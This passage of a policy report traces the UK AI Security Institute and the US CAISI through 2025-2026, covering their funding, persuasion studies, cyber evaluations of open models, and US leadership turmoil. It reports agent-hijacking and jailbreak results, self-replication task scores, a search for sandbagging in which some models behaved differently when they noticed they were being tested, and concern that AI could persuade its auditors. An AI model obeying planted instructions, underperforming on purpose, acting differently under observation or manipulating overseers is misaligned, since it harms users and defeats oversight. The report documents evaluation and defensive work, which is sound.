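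- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. Among other things, they study how designers could shape an AI system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and what it forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, in the hope that developers could predict and steer what kind of model they end up with.

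Bengio had sat on the original taskforce's advisory board, so some of the money went back to the network that had built the institute. But money also went to two economists and two Stanford scientists who work on the mathematics of training, which suggests that the institute was also trying to recruit people from outside that network.

Applicants could easily overlook that a security body was funding them. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the project as research on how to stop AI systems from doing things that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt such things. These are the standard questions of control and alignment with the word "security" added, which let the institute fit its least security-like subject under its new name.

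OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for a programme run by the body that tests their models. The money supports outside researchers, and reviewers choose the projects, so a company can't easily use its contribution to get a kinder evaluation. But the institute could also lose that funding if it falls out with a developer.

### Persuasion as a test of the societal work

After the renaming, the institute published its first paper in the journal *Science*, on persuasion by chatbots. The subject is a useful test of how literally the institute took its new name, because "security" covers persuasion only when somebody hostile directs the chatbot. A literal reading might have cut the work back to foreign influence campaigns.

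*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about politics. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, had a conversation of two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They compared the participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model and professional fact-checkers to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

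Larger models and personal targeting increased persuasion less than commonly feared. A tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 percentage points. By comparison, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training), differed by 3.5 points. Telling the model about the participant added less than half a point on average.

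The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This raised the effect of a small open model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

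The same techniques made the models less accurate, possibly because a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. It also notes that the participants were in a survey experiment, and that people may not choose to sit through long political arguments with a chatbot.

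Half of the paper's ten authors gave the institute as an affiliation. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and the timing of the experiments suggests it was more than unfinished work from the old remit. The third experiment included a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so the researchers ran it at least six weeks after the renaming.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is even better evidence. It compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a year after the institute changed its name. The AI beat the strongest humans by 4.6 points. These were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

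The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching produced no significant improvement. But when the AI had to write messages as short and as slowly as a human's, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

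The paper gives several reasons for concern, including disinformation, scams and the possibility that a misaligned system could win over the people auditing it. The institute argued similarly in its research agenda, calling deception and manipulation a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control. That helps to explain why this part of the societal work did well. It was useful to the colleagues who studied criminals and to those who studied rogue AI, whereas measuring discrimination offered little to either group.

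### Safety and security in one report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. Its cover reads "Safety Security Opportunity", and its chapters are similarly mixed, covering weapons-related science, hacking, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. The institute presents the results in the same way throughout, usually as a graph of the best performance so far.

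| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |
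| Success at simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |

The third row is the most encouraging, though the improvement was uneven. The AI Security Institute had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Basic, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models, and safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker than those against biological misuse. The institute also found that people without a scientific background who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

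The self-replication result needs more caution. It comes from 11 tasks, such as buying computing power or passing banks' identity checks. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in the real world. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no model that reasoned openly about it. But in a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search might also have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

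In the chapter on society, the institute reports that in a representative British survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. During one outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many people described something like withdrawal. Another study found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, but in an experiment, chatbots left people no more misinformed than ordinary internet searches did.

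The institute limited this chapter to effects closely tied to what models can do, and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The chapter also doesn't cover bias, though bias doesn't fit the excluded category very well because it is a property of a model that testers can measure directly.

Ministers described the report a little differently from the institute, which wrote that it had tested models in areas critical to "national security and public safety". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called these areas critical to "innovation and security". The institute continued to use both "safety" and "security". It called its research "AI safety and security" in the agenda, and its list of its work includes a June 2026 joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

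### How far open models lag behind

Kyle had told the institute to test open models as well as closed ones. In July 2026 it published its first public comparison of the two kinds' hacking abilities. A company can monitor or ban users of a closed model, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once it has released a model's weights, and users can then strip out the safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

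The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of exercise. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The main example, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten tries.

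| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute concluded that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. That estimate is fair for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the long attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag there must have been longer than seven months.

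The open models were also cheaper. At their developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

The estimate may be too high, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which may be closer to the closed ones than they look. It may also be too low. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen, and the results don't show how soon an open model could match those. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't translate directly into success against a well-protected company.

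This is security work as the ministers used the term, and probably what Kyle had in mind. But he had said in Munich that Britain could not discuss the results of such tests in public, and the institute publicly named the models and gave their scores and the cost of the attacks.

### Money, staff, leaders and access

The institute grew after the renaming. At the start of 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for people to join its technical staff of more than 100. The figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but that would not explain much of such a large difference.

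| Year | Money | Technical staff | Models and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million announced for the taskforce | One frontier researcher in the ministry in June | Companies agree to tests before release but keep their weights |
| 2024 | Baseline for the promise to keep funding level | 23 early in the year, over 30 by May | 16 models tested by November |
| 2025 | Alignment Project starts with over £15 million, partly from outside | No total in the director's annual review | Over 30 models tested since 2023 |
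| 2026 | Alignment Project reaches £27 million | Over 100 by October | "Priority access to top models" |

The institute's running budget is harder to trace than its grants, because ministers had left it to future spending reviews and neither Kyle's announcement nor Beaumont's review gives an annual figure. The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and nothing in the institute's output suggests a cut.

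The AI Security Institute got a new director, Beaumont, during 2025, but the leadership below that level stayed much the same. The institute lists Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield among the contributors to that December's Trends Report, and all three had joined or started leading research under the Conservatives. A minister could rename the institute quickly, but changing what its scientists wanted to study would probably have meant replacing them, which nobody did.

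The institute also kept its access to frontier systems until summer 2026. Beaumont wrote that it had tested more of them in 2025 than ever before. It had tested 16 in total by November 2024 and more than 30 a year later, so the pace at least hadn't slowed. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute, and Google DeepMind signed a research partnership in late 2025 that covered shared data and joint publications. The institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test defences against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses.

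### Tracing the losses

Bias was the only subject the institute dropped after an instruction from a minister. In the press release announcing the institute's new name, Kyle said it would not focus on bias, and three months later the agenda did not include it. The institute had already been losing interest in the subject, so the renaming probably sped up the loss rather than caused it. The renaming also made the loss harder to reverse, because a director who could have ordered another case study on bias in 2024 would have had to contradict the minister to do so after February 2025.

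Privacy is a weaker case. It was a topic in the founding paper but not in the agenda. However, Kyle never excluded it, and the researchers may have found other subjects more urgent.

The renaming had little to do with the expansion of the institute's societal and alignment work. A month earlier, ministers had accepted Matt Clifford's recommendation to expand safety and resilience research, and the Societal Resilience team, which the institute describes as new for 2025, closely matches it. The criminal misuse team is the main addition that clearly came with the renaming.

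The institute was already withholding results in 2024, under its old name, so its later omissions may not be a consequence of becoming a security body. It left its work on dual-use science out of its published agenda because the work was sensitive, and it did not name the models or companies behind the results in the Trends Report.

The AI Security Institute's testing is limited by its voluntary arrangement with developers. The institute acknowledges in an appendix to the Trends Report that it often lacks access to the tools for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). A determined attacker could fine-tune a stolen or downloaded model, so the institute may be underestimating what the most dangerous users could do. It can get those tools only if the companies provide them voluntarily or a law compels them to, and Kyle had postponed the law.

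## What the American centre tested and published, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the American centre published five evaluations, all of models from Chinese companies. It also tested American models, but in private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The only test reports devoted to American models in NIST's running list of the centre's work are the joint ones with Britain from late 2024, before the centre was renamed.

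Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked for both kinds of testing in his June 2025 mission statement. The early reports on Chinese models covered most of his questions about foreign systems, from their abilities to their political influence, but the later reports covered much less.

| Model | Published | Overall ability | Security and safeguards | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every test | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | Measured |
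| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but below GPT-5 at hacking and software | No results | Measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Mixed | No results |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 23 July 2026 | Hacking only: above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from hacking | No results |

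### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

The first and broadest report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

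The gap was wider in the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does the attacker's task instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. R1-0528 also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

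The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's December report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, is more informative because it gives the actual rates, whereas a ratio can sound dramatic even if both rates are low. K2 Thinking's answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. These scores are not comparable with September's because the centre had added questions.

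The centre called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at hacking and mathematics. That slightly understates the gain. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking test, but on another K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. K2 Thinking also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. In its first month, people downloaded it a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek R1.

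The centre began to express the gap between the two countries in months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, which comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The centre fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

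V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of only about two months.

The size of the lag in months depends a lot on which tests are included. On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for a gap. V4 fell behind on harder material, scoring 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting programs in another language, 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

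The fullest of the later reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when Z.ai released it on 16 June. It found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In June the British institute also found the two models similar on its own set of short hacking tasks, which makes it less likely that either body's choice of tests produced the result.

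GLM-5.2 also did well on security. The centre tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models, though easier than closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most of the centre's 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit and stated no such purpose. The safeguards seem to have responded more to a request's wording than to the task itself. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

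Six days after that report, the American and British bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Moonshot AI planned to release K3's weights by 27 July, so defenders got a few days' warning. On The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack on a company, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

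The testers also tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 used none of them to achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models did so with 20 on average. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run, so the test was hurried and had a wider margin of error than usual.

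### The arguments over method

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford angrily called the September 2025 report a political "hit piece". He discloses that he makes uncensored AI models himself.

He is right that the centre presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data in DeepSeek's models, which matters because Lutnick had specifically asked it to look for backdoors. He also accuses the centre of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, and its weights, which people can run on their own machines without sending prompts anywhere. That is a fair complaint about general talk of national security risk, but it doesn't affect the findings on hijacking and jailbreaks, which concern how the model behaves wherever it runs.

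The centre did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, contrary to Hartford's claim, but it left out well-known ones such as Meta's Llama. He also objected to private benchmarks because outsiders can't check them. The argument for keeping them private is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on any questions they have seen. The centre later added that it had committed to its V4 benchmarks in advance rather than picking them for their results. Outsiders still have to take the private scores on trust, but V4 also did badly on the public hacking challenges, so secrecy alone can't explain the gap.

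Some details of the later reports are hard to reconcile with a campaign against Chinese companies. The centre found V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its main finding on cost from the previous year. It also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

Hartford has a better point about political bias, because the centre never published a test of whether American models favour American narratives. How it ran Chinese models also matters here. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warned that tests through the companies' own services might give different results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a difference. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive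 in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not.

After the centre stopped reporting on censorship, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study, outside researchers kept measuring it and still found plenty. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models help with ordinary political claims and with claims critical of China that are common in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Pro helped with the China-critical claims 55 percentage points less often, and Kimi K3 64 points less often. Moonshot also blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before they reached the model, which tests of downloaded weights would miss.

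### What the reports were for

When the British and American institutes tested o1 in 2024, they gave OpenAI their findings before release so the company could act on them. The DeepSeek report had a different audience. Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the report could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. It quoted one of them, Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to do so.

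The centre could also publish such reports without asking anyone's permission. It needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and it might lose that access if it published an embarrassing result. It doesn't run this risk with a Chinese company that has already released its model's weights, so Chinese models were the natural subject for a public report even apart from politics.

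The 2026 reports are more useful for safety than the first because they give defenders an idea of how long they have to prepare, as the British institute's work on open models does.

People familiar with the matter said in June that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, the last before the halt that ABC News reported in November.

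### Private tests for American developers

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements, which were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

| Developer | Under Biden | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memorandum of August 2024 | Renegotiated |
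| OpenAI | Memorandum of August 2024 | Renegotiated |
| xAI | An agreement that neither side announced | Public agreement |
| Google DeepMind | None announced | New agreement |
| Microsoft | None announced | New agreement |

NIST said the changes reflected Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed. Like the old agreements, the new ones are meant to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. Another stated purpose is to keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition".

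The centre's access to American models seems to have deepened as well as widened. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can find out what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, the centre ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

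The new agreements also support testing in classified settings. According to the mission statement on NIST's page for the centre, it still leads only unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones. They can take part through TRAINS, the centre's taskforce on national security testing. The taskforce's founding announcement listed six bodies, and in May 2026 NIST added a note that it had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies. The two counts may differ in how they treat an agency and its parent department, but TRAINS clearly survived the change of administration and probably grew.

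### Guidance on agents and measurement

Lutnick also asked for guidelines and voluntary standards. Most of what the centre wrote was about how to measure AI systems well, and much less was about how to make them safe. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. Benchmark scores are usually reported as a single average, which makes it easy to overlook how much they depend on the particular questions. In a second document, the centre proposed a type of statistical model that accounts separately for differences between AI models and between questions. NIST tested this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods. A third document covered the monitoring of AI systems after deployment.

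In a list of open problems, NIST warned that claims about what a model can do often go beyond what the test measured. Correct answers to mathematics problems, for example, do not establish that a model can reason mathematically. Lutnick went much further beyond the test results when he concluded from 19 benchmarks that American AI "dominates".

The centre's work on agents went beyond the hijacking tests. It launched an initiative to make agents secure enough for people to adopt with confidence and to help them work with one another, and published an article about agents that cheat on evaluations. Two further agreements concerned how the government and others test AI:

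- The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, agreed to work with the centre on evaluating AI before agencies acquire it.
- OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, agreed to research ways of testing AI while the model, the data or the questions stay confidential, as NIST's *Announcement* (2026) explains.

OpenMined's methods could eventually ease the problem British testers ran into in 2023, when companies refused to hand over their models' weights. But one possible use NIST mentions is measuring productivity gains, which is closer to the centre's new purpose than to its old one.

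The centre also kept working with other governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In a July 2026 guide, NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to the centre's draft on benchmarks for advice on testing agents. This is a modest influence over international standards, well short of the "dominance" Lutnick wanted. NIST's list of the centre's output includes nothing about his instruction to resist foreign regulation, though officials would probably do that in meetings rather than in publications.

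### A chemistry test that outlasted two names

In February 2025, as its first director was leaving and NIST was preparing mass layoffs, the centre announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. The government chose the subject of the resulting benchmark, which appeared on 28 October 2026, after the centre had changed its name twice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, as a set of 600 chemistry questions that experts wrote and PhD-level reviewers checked.

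DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same laboratory process might produce a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. Models usually answered even when they recognised that the answer might be misused, and the researchers found no sign that they refused more when the risk was high and the benefit low.

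Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy on exam questions is only indirect evidence of that, since a novice might not understand a correct answer or be able to act on it. A human uplift study, like those the British institute runs, would be a better test.

DualChem is still good evidence of continuity. The AI Safety Institute had included chemical risks in its programme under Biden, and work begun under that name continued after the centre's mission changed and it was renamed twice. Scale published the results itself, as the centre had by then largely stopped publishing its own.

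### What disappeared and what sits elsewhere in NIST

NIST is much larger than the centre, so other NIST divisions may cover subjects that are missing from the centre's output.

| Earlier work at the centre | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Public reports on American models, written with Britain | None since the o1 report of December 2024, though private testing continued |
| Other joint publications with Britain | Continued, with the Kimi K3 assessment |
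| Guidelines for developers on managing misuse | A second draft before the renaming, but no final version in NIST's list |
| Bias, privacy and individual rights | Dropped from the mission |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Dropped from the mission |
| "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in the consortium | Removed from the members' agreement in March 2025 |
| Loss of control | No published test of deception or self-replication |

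The first row is probably the biggest loss. The centre's staff may know more about American models than they did in 2024, since they have tested more of them and with fewer safeguards in the way. But the public knows less, and nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether a worrying result led to any change. The lack of published work on loss of control is harder to interpret, because the centre may have studied it in some of its private evaluations, and the Action Plan had given the centre some related work.

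The centre, at least, appears to have abandoned the bias and content work, since its later guidance addresses neither subject. The misuse guidelines may only have stalled, since the uplift draft of November 2026 covers some of the same topics. NIST is taking comments on that draft until 22 February.

Other parts of NIST were also doing work that would have suited the AI Safety Institute's name. In November 2026 the agency's cybersecurity and privacy programme released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which overlaps with the centre's own hijacking research. NIST is also setting up a way to test models on data that developers have not seen. It lists this project under its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, and Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch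 in July. There is no sign that either project began at the centre and moved, so they are better evidence that NIST spreads its AI work across the agency than that it rescued projects from the centre.

NIST's cybersecurity programme also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and also harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Engineers regard malfunctions and unintended actions as safety problems, and at NIST the cybersecurity staff took them up.

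## Leadership, law and White House control in the United States, 2026

The centre kept testing models throughout 2026, but its staff lost much of their influence over what happened to the results. In April, the White House reportedly forced out a new director after four days. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. That month, a House committee unanimously passed a bill to give the centre a statutory basis, but the bill then stalled.

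### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

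The Commerce Department's account was blander. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. She also described Burns as still being onboarded, so the two accounts differ on whether he had taken up the post.

The quarrel with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The dispute did not concern the centre's tests, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, at the time. But most people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned it at a handful of companies and nonprofits, so the centre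 has noticeably fewer candidates if the White House rules out former employees of one of those companies.

The department replaced Burns the same week with Chris Fall, whom a department spokesman announced as the centre's "next Director". Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, spent three years at the research organisation MITRE, and most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary.

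Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months. Neither he nor the department gave a public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports a department official's claim that Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset, which the April announcement had not mentioned. Officials also said that Raman had spent recent weeks assessing candidates and that they expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The post was still empty almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press's story on the centre.

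### The order of 2 June

Between Fall's appointment and his resignation, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a new process for examining models before release and gave the leading roles to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

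A developer could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose some of those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, possibly well before the public does. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design this process and added a clause stating that the section did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

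The order does not name the centre. The three lead agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but they could have done so without involving the centre's testers. Less than a year earlier, Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned the centre to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. The new benchmarks also cover only hacking, not loss of control or biological weapons, which the centre tests for.

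The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that assessments under the order might build on the centre's existing evaluations. That would have saved work, since the centre already had agreements with the main developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. But some officials believed that Trump was giving a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director.

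The centre was left out again in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department was among the participants, but the announcement did not mention the centre, according to CNBC, as cited in the Ukrainian article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026).

Describing AI testing as a national security task helped the centre's supporters defend it in 2025, but the same description gave the NSA a strong claim to the work in 2026. A measurement agency can hardly argue that it knows more about hacking than the country's signals intelligence service, though it can argue that it is better placed to publish.

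### The halt in publication

On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

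The concern about misuse is reasonable for some findings, since a detailed report on what a model can do might help attackers choose their tools. But the centre was already keeping its results on American models private, so for those models the instruction mostly formalised existing practice. Its effect on reports about Chinese models was less clear. The centre published two of these in July, including one with the British institute, so the pause either had exceptions or did not take full effect immediately.

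There had been an earlier sign of this reticence. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The department did not explain why. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supported many of the centre's early advocates.)

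Members of both parties objected to the halt, and both made arguments about China. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical, and asked them to let the agency and the centre work together and to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings would help American researchers build better tests.

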